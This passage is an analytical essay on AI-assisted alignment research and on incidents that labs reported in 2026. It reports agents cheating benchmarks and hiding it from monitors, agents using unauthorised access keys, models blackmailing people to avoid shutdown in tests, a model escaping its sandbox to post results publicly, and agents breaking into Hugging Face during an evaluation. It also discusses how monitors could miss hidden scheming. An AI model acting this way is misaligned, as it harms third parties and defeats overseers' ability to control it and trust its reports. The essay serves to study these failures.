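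Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures. They fell by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and all five still passed the evaluator's check. Chance alone can move a score on 200 test prompts by about six or seven points either way. The evaluator rejected a method only if the plausible range of scores after training lay entirely below the range before it, so a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points for the method to be rejected. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that this check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that nothing changed.

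No single drop in instruction-following is convincing, but if training had no effect on it, ten drops out of ten would be as unlikely as ten heads in a row. The results aren't fully independent, since some runs shared a model and all used the same prompts, but the loss is probably real. Chen and colleagues first wrote that the methods worked "while preserving general capability", but changed this to "largely preserving" in a later version of the paper.

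Repairs may also make a model refuse harmless requests. The clearest evidence on this comes from two much bigger runs, in which twelve agents spent a week reducing ten failures at once in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. The ten failures overlapped with the original list but also included self-harm and child safety. The score again depended on the share of the gap closed, this time on Petri audits.

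Fixing one failure seldom made another much worse, but there was a trade-off with helpfulness. For the smaller model, the best acceptable version scored 21.6%, while the highest-scoring version reached 48.0% but failed the check for excessive refusals. Of the 73 versions that failed at least one check, 69 failed that one. For the larger model, the best acceptable version scored 38.7%, and every version that scored higher refused too much.

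The check was strict. On a scale from 1 to 10, raters gave the 48.0% version an average of 1.87 for excessive refusal, compared with 1.01 for the model before training. Some developers might accept that increase in exchange for twice the safety gain. The agents can't settle how much helpfulness to give up for safety, so people made that decision in this study when they chose the threshold.

### The comparison with human researchers

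Chen and colleagues paid 28 safety researchers for 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures. The researchers averaged 2.5 years in the field, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They could spend up to eight hours on an idea, under the same rules as the agents. Chen's team then implemented each idea, trained the model three times with different random seeds, and scored the results.

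The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the human idea. On jailbreaks, the agents' best method closed 67% of the gap, compared with 10% for the best human idea. On reward hacking and social bias, every human idea scored zero.

The people had to submit a plan without seeing any scores, while an agent could see which benchmark was lowering its method's score and try to fix that in the next attempt. The scoring widened this difference, because a human idea got zero if it worked on two benchmarks but just missed on the third, or if it failed the check on general ability. Most researchers would have found and fixed some of these problems in an afternoon of experiments. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

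The agents' figure is also the highest of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and the random error in each score had a standard deviation of five points, the best score would be about 13 points too high by luck. An error of that size can't explain the difference on jailbreaks, but it could matter on deception, where the human ideas came closest. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents' best deception method was 20% ahead of the best human proposal.

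The same summary gives much more striking numbers for deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. But the 85% is the average of the winning methods from several runs, and the 20% is the average of all six human ideas, including the failures. The comparison therefore favors the agents, since winning methods almost always score higher than the average of all methods tried.

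On deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method were much alike. Both trained the model on its own honest answers so that it would give the same answer under pressure as when asked plainly. The agent added pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model had to affirm the first and correct the second, so it couldn't succeed by contradicting everything. This is a clever refinement of a published method, and the researcher who wrote the human version had also planned examples to keep the model from contradicting everything.

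#### Whether the agents needed a human idea to start from

In another 30 runs, the agents started from one of the human ideas, with instructions to implement it faithfully and then improve it or move on. They did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. Giving each of the five agents a different human idea didn't help either. Those teams tried a wider range of methods at first, but the extra variety was gone after about 20 attempts.

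Chen and colleagues infer that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers, but the experiment shows only that adding one more human idea made no measurable difference in this setup. All the runs drew on the same survey of human research, and people had already chosen the failures, checked the benchmarks by hand and written the rules.

Cost is a stronger argument for using agents. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour to run an agent, not counting the chips for training, and $150 an hour for a researcher. They suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks, agents should search for promising methods, and people should refine what the agents find.

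### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In most of the study, a strong model repaired much weaker ones. Bootstrapping requires a weaker model to repair a stronger one, so Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. That version had received some initial training with alignment-related data, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 worked on all ten failures together and could only create training data, not invent training methods. Checks rejected any version that got significantly worse on any one failure, refused more harmless requests, or more often recognised that it was being tested.

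In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 training examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8, which had full alignment training, closed 72%.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to Leike's plan, and the result is encouraging. But the two models differ little in general ability, with Sonnet 5 scoring 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Opus 4.8 scoring 158. The 65% is also the best of many attempts, measured on the same audit whose score the agent was trying to improve, and the audits of deception show how much two measures of the same failure can differ.

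Anthropic calls the winning solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. That comparison overstates the agent's advantage, because production training has to address far more than these ten failures. No one tested whether the improvement lasts after further extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer would need to know before replacing any of its usual training with 2,400 examples.

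### Cheating

After the runs, an AI monitor read the record of each of the 1,601 attempts, including the agent's written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed everything the monitor flagged. They found cheating in 39 attempts (2.4%), some of which involved more than one kind.

- In 26, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".
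- In 10, it built training data that imitated the format of a benchmark, while trying to keep the monitor from noticing.
- In 8, it disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would approve it.

Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for the alignment failure it targeted, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. None became a method that Chen and colleagues reported.

So cheating probably didn't produce the main results. The 2.4% figure is much weaker evidence of how often agents cheat, because it counts only what the monitor caught. A monitor that caught every agent that wrote down its plan to cheat, and no others, would report 39 cases whether there were no hidden ones or 400. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of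 future models. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

An agent that was trying to cheat might go beyond resubmitting a model and tamper with the scoring or quietly select the runs that suited it. Researchers could learn more about the monitor by planting well-hidden cheats and counting how many it finds. The reviewer was also the same model as the agents, so it may share their blind spots.

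### Other tests of agents in 2026

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) gave agents a narrower version of this job a few months earlier. The system starts from one example of bad behaviour. It guesses what kinds of request cause the problem, writes harmful requests of each kind along with harmless counterparts, and trains the model on a mixture of these and ordinary data. An agent adjusts the mixture and the training settings after each round, but the basic method stays the same.

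In a model with seven billion parameters, this reduced flattery on an outside benchmark from 68% to 42% and raised a score for political neutrality from 46% to 70%, with little change in general ability. A second model, Llama 3.1, lost existing knowledge much more easily. With the settings that had suited the first model, Llama's score on a knowledge test dropped from 46% to 12%. The agent had to use 85% of the training data to prevent this loss, and flattery fell by only a little over two percentage points. A fix can therefore depend heavily on the model, which makes the successful transfers to larger models in the ten-failure study more impressive.

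Agents do less well when the job is broader. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten hours on one GPU to get a raw language model, which had only had its initial training on text, to do well on a given benchmark. They used four small models and seven benchmarks, including mathematics, medical advice and creative writing. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%. The raw models averaged 7.5%, or 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples. The versions the models' developers had trained for general use averaged 51.1%.

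The agents sometimes outperformed a model's developer on narrow targets. One agent trained a Google model to call software functions correctly 89% of the time, compared with 67% for Google's own version. The agent had an advantage because it had to train the model for only one task, while Google had trained its version for many. The agents in the ten-failure study had a similar advantage, since they worked on one failure at a time and began with models that developers had already trained to be useful.

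These scores date from March 2026, and agents were improving fast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had averaged 9.9%, and Opus 4.5, released two months later, 17.1%. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, submitting a model that its developer had already trained, or using access keys they had found, without permission, to generate data. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) cites a later version of the benchmark designed to make such cheating harder, so newer scores may not be comparable.

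### Failures without a quick test

The agents in the ten-failure study could try so many methods because each took about 30 minutes to train and could be tested on existing benchmarks. Chen and colleagues expect some of the more serious failures to appear only when a model has worked on its own for days. If each attempt took five days to train and test, five agents would need 150 days to make 150 attempts. More agents could work in parallel, but they would learn less from one another's results. Capabilities research often gets quicker feedback, so alignment could fall behind even if it improves steadily.

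Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which methods will work, so that agents run only the most promising experiments. Wen, Si and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 to make such predictions. It was moderately accurate on published ideas, but wrong often enough that many ideas would still need testing.

Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too rare or minor in earlier models for anyone to measure. Chen and colleagues propose a forecaster that would learn from past generations of models which failures tend to appear in the next one, and a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. Either would help agents start work sooner. But someone would still have to judge whether the new test measures the right thing. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this kind of hard-to-supervise work, and this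 study deliberately left it out.

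## What laboratories report about AI-assisted research and about failures they repaired

The agents that repaired ten alignment failures worked on problems that already had tests. AI systems inside the laboratories also do research that wasn't chosen for being easy to score, and some have failed in ways that no test covered. Most of what outsiders know about this comes from Anthropic's and OpenAI's measurements of their own work and accounts of their own accidents.

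### How much of the research AI does

Only Leike's account deals specifically with alignment research. In *Alignment is not solved*, he wrote that by January 2026 Claude was writing almost all of the code for Anthropic's alignment researchers and could run standard jobs, such as testing or fine-tuning a model, mostly on its own. It also carried out automated audits and did most of the reading of transcripts, which record what a tested model wrote and did. Since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had been passing the alignment team's interview on brainstorming research ideas.

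Leike also reported an informal poll from late 2025 in which alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. Giving up a quarter of a team makes sense only if the tools make each remaining person at least a third more productive (1/0.75 ≈ 1.33). For a tenth of the team, the gain must be at least 11%. These are guesses by people whose employer sells the tools, and the tools have improved since. But the managers were estimating how much the tools help, whereas most later figures count activity.

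The later figures also cover AI research in general, most of which isn't alignment work. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from 1% in March, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale Anthropic used, which was developed by Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from level 0, where people work without AI, to level 5, where AI works with no person involved. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the company's research work had reached at least level 3, and none had reached level 5.

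Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal documents, and says it used its own models to make the ratings. Errors in the ratings are unlikely to explain the whole rise from 1% to 26%. But the share could have jumped after a modest improvement if many tasks were just below level 4 in March and just above it by August.

The index also doesn't measure how much AI speeds up the work. If the 26% is a share of working time, the AI-led work takes people no time, and everything else stays the same, output could grow by at most 35% (1/0.74 ≈ 1.35). The real effect could be smaller, because people have to supervise the AI-led work, or larger, because AI speeds up much of the rest too.

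Anthropic also disclosed how it divided its computing power, which bears on the worry that companies won't use their AI labour for alignment. In one week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power for AI research went to safety work. For research carried out by AI, the share was about 12%. Reuters reports that Anthropic counted work that served safety and capabilities equally as capabilities work, so the true shares may be somewhat higher. The higher share for research done by AI fits Leike's argument that automation makes it easier to shift effort towards alignment, although one week is a small sample and the share is still low.

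In the same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Until June, they had worked less in total than people did. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000.

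eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure of 3.1 measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Monitoring training runs was one of the uses that grew during 2026. An agent that watches a run all night adds a full workday to the total, even if a person would have checked it only twice.

OpenAI's data on completed tasks are more informative. An AI classifier judged whether agents had done what researchers asked, and success rates generally rose between January and July. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI left out cases where it couldn't establish the outcome, and these probably include much of the fuzzy work that matters most for alignment.

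OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of it. That measure probably understates the agents' influence, since a decision to drop a line of research takes far less text than the code for an experiment. Still, OpenAI says that people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. It expects overall research to speed up less than these figures rise, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time. One of the figures, the number of experiments per researcher, was at its highest since January 2025, but researchers also had much more computing power.

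### Agents on questions without a score

Outsiders have tested what happens when an agent has to direct the research itself. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central question from each of two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. Neither paper was public yet, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and access to chips for experiments. The agent had to write a paper good enough for the conference, which was graded by researchers who wrote the original papers and had spent months on the same question.

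One question, from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, is close to alignment. It was about how the "personas" that a language model can adopt are structured and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables of data is receiving data unlike its training data.

| | Personas | Changed data |
|---|---|---|
| How soon the agent settled on a direction | After 5 hours, having planned 42 | It had dropped all six of its approaches within 14 hours |
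| Share of the $3,000 it spent | Just over a third | About 40% |
| References in its paper, and in the original | 16, and 52 | 36, and 69 |
| Original author's score out of 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |

The agents did all the engineering without help, apart from one bug in the software that ran them. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty set-ups on rented chips and ran hundreds of experiments. Beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The researchers who wrote the original papers found the agents' first hypotheses sensible and much like their own early ideas.

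The agents responded poorly when those hypotheses failed. An agent would test an ambitious idea on a small, hand-picked or artificial dataset, get a poor result and move to something less interesting. The agent working on changed data eventually argued that no detector of the kind it was looking for could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap" because the agent had tried only a few signals.

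Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in the logs. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. In five cases, a helper agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught it each time. So the paper on changed data illustrates what Bowkis and colleagues fear from AI systems that aren't scheming. It reported its numbers accurately, but its conclusion didn't follow from them. If the paper had been about warning signs of misalignment, a safety assessor might have read that no such signs exist, when the agent had only run a few weak tests and found none.

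The experiment also offers evidence on whether research is easier to judge than to produce. The agents regularly sent their drafts to an AI reviewer that was given only the finished paper. In fifteen rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance, and it raised most of the objections that the human experts later made. But it listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. When one outside reviewing tool gave a more favorable review than the others, both agents gave that review too much weight.

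This suggests that AI systems can already criticise research better than they can do it, which Leike's plan requires. However, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this. They would need some good papers in the sample to test whether the reviewer can distinguish them from bad ones.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The reviewers were also co-authors of the study, whose core team is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed them towards weak negative results. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, went wrong in similar ways, except that this agent spent its $3,000 in just over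 two days and had little left for writing the paper. Stronger models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

The results are consistent with the laboratories' figures. OpenAI's claim is about an AI intern that does well-defined tasks under direction. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were good at such tasks but failed at deciding when a question was settled, when to start again and which criticism mattered. Leike says these decisions take up only a very small fraction of his team's time, so automating the rest would still save a lot of work. But a team that runs ten times as many experiments must make them far more often.

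### Blackmail in test scenarios

Laboratories' accounts of their own failures are the closest thing AI has to accident reports. One concerns agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent deliberately harms people to protect itself or reach a goal. Researchers discovered it by testing models in invented scenarios. Leike writes that most of the leading models of early 2025 would readily blackmail people to avoid being shut down. This and other signs of misbehaviour made him nervous enough to write a memo to his colleagues at Anthropic.

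The cause of the blackmail is less certain. One worry was that large-scale reinforcement learning would turn models into deceptive agents with goals of their own. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests alignment methods, favours another explanation. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he suggests that a model learns many characters from human writing, including the villainous AIs of fiction, and that later training can accidentally bring one of them out.

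Anthropic changed the training by adding example answers for the model to imitate, new situations for reinforcement learning, and artificial data for the reward model. This was a small effort, mostly by one researcher. Leike reports that agentic misalignment fell to "essentially 0" with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and stayed there.

Anthropic therefore fixed the behaviour without first establishing the cause. Without an explanation, it is hard to predict which new situations might bring the problem back. The investigators of the Comet crashes, by contrast, could explain why the metal had cracked. Leike adds that training could just as easily push a model the other way, and that making an evil version of Claude would be "pretty easy".

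The check also depends on the model not recognising the tests. Anthropic found that one set of training data was making Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to notice when it was being tested, and removed that data. Leike reports that the finished model was both much less aware of tests and much less misaligned. If good scores had come mainly from the model spotting tests, removing the data should have made them worse. The result is therefore evidence that the model's behaviour improved outside tests too, though other parts of the training may also have changed, and Leike's report covers only Anthropic's models.

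### A model that wouldn't give up

Another failure was discovered while people were using a model for real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When this model ran into a restriction, it often looked for a way around it, whereas earlier models would stop and report back. In one case, it got out of its isolated environment and posted its results on a public website, although it was instructed to share them only inside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

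OpenAI traced the problem partly to the model's persistence and partly to its models getting worse at remembering their instructions as a task went on. Its safeguards had also checked only one action at a time, so they could miss a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to a result nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the observed failures into new tests. It trained the model to retain its instructions over long tasks and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it. To check the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious attempt to get round the safeguards over several weeks.

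Replaying old incidents is a sensible check, but it mostly shows that the monitor recognises the kind of failure it was built for. OpenAI similarly writes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. According to its later technical report, it found the same day that its own agents had probably carried out an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face had noticed the attack before OpenAI did and had disclosed it four days earlier.

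The agents had been taking a test of hacking ability when they broke into another company's computers. If they did this to do better on the test, it was an extreme case of reward hacking.

OpenAI shut down the service in which its models run code during training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and had people attack them to look for weaknesses. OpenAI gave two reasons for stronger safeguards in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026): the incident, and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in the company's risk framework.

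According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, monitors now cover all training and testing in which OpenAI's strongest models use tools, rather than only the riskiest runs. They read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, check its internal activity for warning signs, and pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator that can alert staff. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

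The extension to testing matters because in July, when OpenAI had just finished repairing the safeguards around a model its staff were using, the next failure came from agents in an evaluation. A repair protects only the places where developers install it, so they also have to ask where else the same kind of failure could happen.

OpenAI got a good result from a simulated hacking test, reported by R&D World, in which it planted decoy targets and set its safeguards to observe without intervening. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of attempts. Astra left them alone and solved 1.3% of the tasks by legitimate means, so it failed nearly all of them, but without cheating. The figures are OpenAI's own, and a model that recognised the decoys would also have left them alone.

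### What the repairs show about correction

LeCun could fairly cite these cases as support. Developers found most of the faults by running the systems and then changed the training or the safeguards. OpenAI's tests hadn't covered what its long-running model would do, so the company learned about it from use. None of these incidents was fatal, unlike many accidents in aviation's early decades.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough, has argued that this pattern will last. Transformer quotes his view that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He reasons that a new model won't suddenly gain a decisive advantage, because training is enormously expensive, models improve fairly slowly during training, and progress has been smooth so far.

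The incidents of 2026 are consistent with that, but they also show that correction depends on someone noticing the failure and on being able to reverse its effects. Hugging Face noticed the attack and told people about it. If agents had broken into an organisation that didn't notice, OpenAI might have learned nothing, and its safeguards would have looked fine. The model that posted its results publicly did no obvious harm, but OpenAI couldn't take back the method once others were using it. If the information had been more dangerous, closing the post quickly would have made little difference.

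Boaz Barak, who thinks safety takes continuing work, is less optimistic than Garriga-Alonso. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he writes that models have become better aligned by several measures as they have become more capable. But people also use them for more important things, and he thinks alignment is improving too slowly to keep up. A rate of misbehaviour that is tolerable in a chatbot may be too high for an agent with access to a company's systems.

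Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, according to Mint, and the company's monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in the month. If the rate of misbehaviour halves while the number of actions grows tenfold, there will be five times as many incidents.

### When repairs reach only visible failures

Hubinger worries instead about models that behave well wherever people can check and badly where they can't. He considers today's models pretty well aligned and expects developers to succeed at removing misbehaviour that is easy to detect. But he argues that all the misaligned behaviour they have had to fix so far has been of that kind. The models wrote their bad intentions into their reasoning, misbehaved openly, and fell for made-up scenarios. He therefore thinks that past success is little evidence about the harder case.

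He gives two reasons to expect misalignment to become better hidden. First, more capable models will be better at hiding it, and models already show signs of recognising when they are being tested. Second, more capable models can play a deceptive character more convincingly. A weak model can imitate a scheming robot from a film, but it would do a poor job of imitating a real superintelligence that wanted to deceive people. A more capable model could imitate the superintelligence well, and training that rewards success may begin to favour that character over the clumsy robot.

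The failures at OpenAI fit his description of visible failures. The long-running model wrote, both in its reasoning and in comments to the user, that it was trying to get around a security check. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning would catch that, but it would do much less well against a model that had learned to keep such plans out of its reasoning.

Hubinger was most worried about training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business for profit, because money, influence and staying in operation all help with such tasks. In early 2024, he estimated a 20–25% chance that this would be a catastrophic problem, and a 5–10% chance for misalignment arising from a model's initial training on text. He has since lowered the second estimate to 1–5%. When he wrote the post, he thought developers had barely begun such long-term training. OpenAI's long-running model was a step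 in that direction, and its persistence caused the kind of trouble he would expect early in such training. OpenAI's account gives no sign that the model had hidden long-term goals.

Barak partly answers Hubinger by arguing that people can no longer reliably supervise everything models do, yet alignment has kept improving. He says this was possible because researchers have seen little significant scheming or collusion, so they can use models to monitor other models. He calls this perhaps the most important good news about AI safety so far. Hubinger, writing a few months earlier, said that people could still understand what models do by reading the transcripts. Both can be right, since a person may be able to follow any single transcript without having time to read them all. Anthropic's system for reviewing past activity flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks, and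 people see about 50.

Barak's optimism rests on the observation that the hidden part of the problem is small now, and he doesn't claim that it must stay small. He says that researchers have to keep watching for scheming, because models already understand their situation well, and if they began to scheme, it would be hard to measure their alignment, let alone improve it.

Barak wrote in early 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, so that observation is worth checking again. But Barak's approach would fail if a monitor covered up for the model it watches, which is different from breaking into another company.

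Neither man thinks developers can leave the problem to AI. Barak still expects progress to take many rounds of experiments on honesty, monitoring and following instructions. He expects AI to help with these but not to be a "magic bullet".

Hubinger calls handing the hard parts of alignment research to AI systems "a very good plan", but wants people to work on those parts too. These systems will also need aligning, which may require solving some of the hard problems first. People who have never worked on a problem can't tell whether an AI system is handling it well. And if companies are racing, there may be too little time to leave all the hard parts to the end.

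To address hidden failures, Hubinger proposes practising on models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive, where they know the right answer. Developers would work out a training procedure on these models, then use it on a real model whose alignment they couldn't fully check. He expects this to become the strongest available evidence that a training procedure is safe. This is still trial and error, but the errors happen in models built for the purpose.

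### Evidence before training continues

A safety case would use that kind of evidence before a failure. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces them to industries where accidents can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, so that a company would have to explain why a system is safe enough to train as well as to release. The attack on Hugging Face shows why that matters, since it came from a test rather than a product.

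In August 2026, OpenAI similarly delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained smaller models, checked its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment, according to a company statement quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI later said that the run went ahead on 28 August. It has also said that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

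Such a rule combines LeCun's approach with that of his critics. Suppose a developer argues that a training run is safe for three reasons: the agents can't reach outside systems, a monitor would stop any attempt, and smaller models trained in the same way made no such attempts. The developer has to make this argument in advance, as LeCun's critics want, but each reason is also a prediction that events can refute. If an agent reaches an outside system, the first reason is false, and training stops until the developer has a better argument. Engineers would still learn from failures, but they would have agreed beforehand which failures require them to stop.

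The reason based on smaller models is the weakest of the three, because the larger model may behave differently. Assessors would also have to notice when the reasons depend on one another. A model that can break out of its environment might also be able to deceive the monitor, and then both protections would fail. A safety case makes such assumptions easier to see, but people still have to judge them, and Bowkis and colleagues doubt that they do so well.

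It also matters who decides, because a company that has spent heavily on a training run has a strong reason to find its own argument convincing. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for mandatory safety rules and for companies to slow down voluntarily. OpenAI also wants the law to require companies to track publicly how far AI is automating their research. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) reports that Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to its employees'. These evaluators could check figures such as the 26% and look for failures that the company has missed or would rather not publish.

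How much such a rule slows a company down depends heavily on what it covers. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, computing power for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week. Use by other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. By these figures, the total fell by only about 2%. The restriction gave OpenAI time to study Astra while most of the chips kept training other models.
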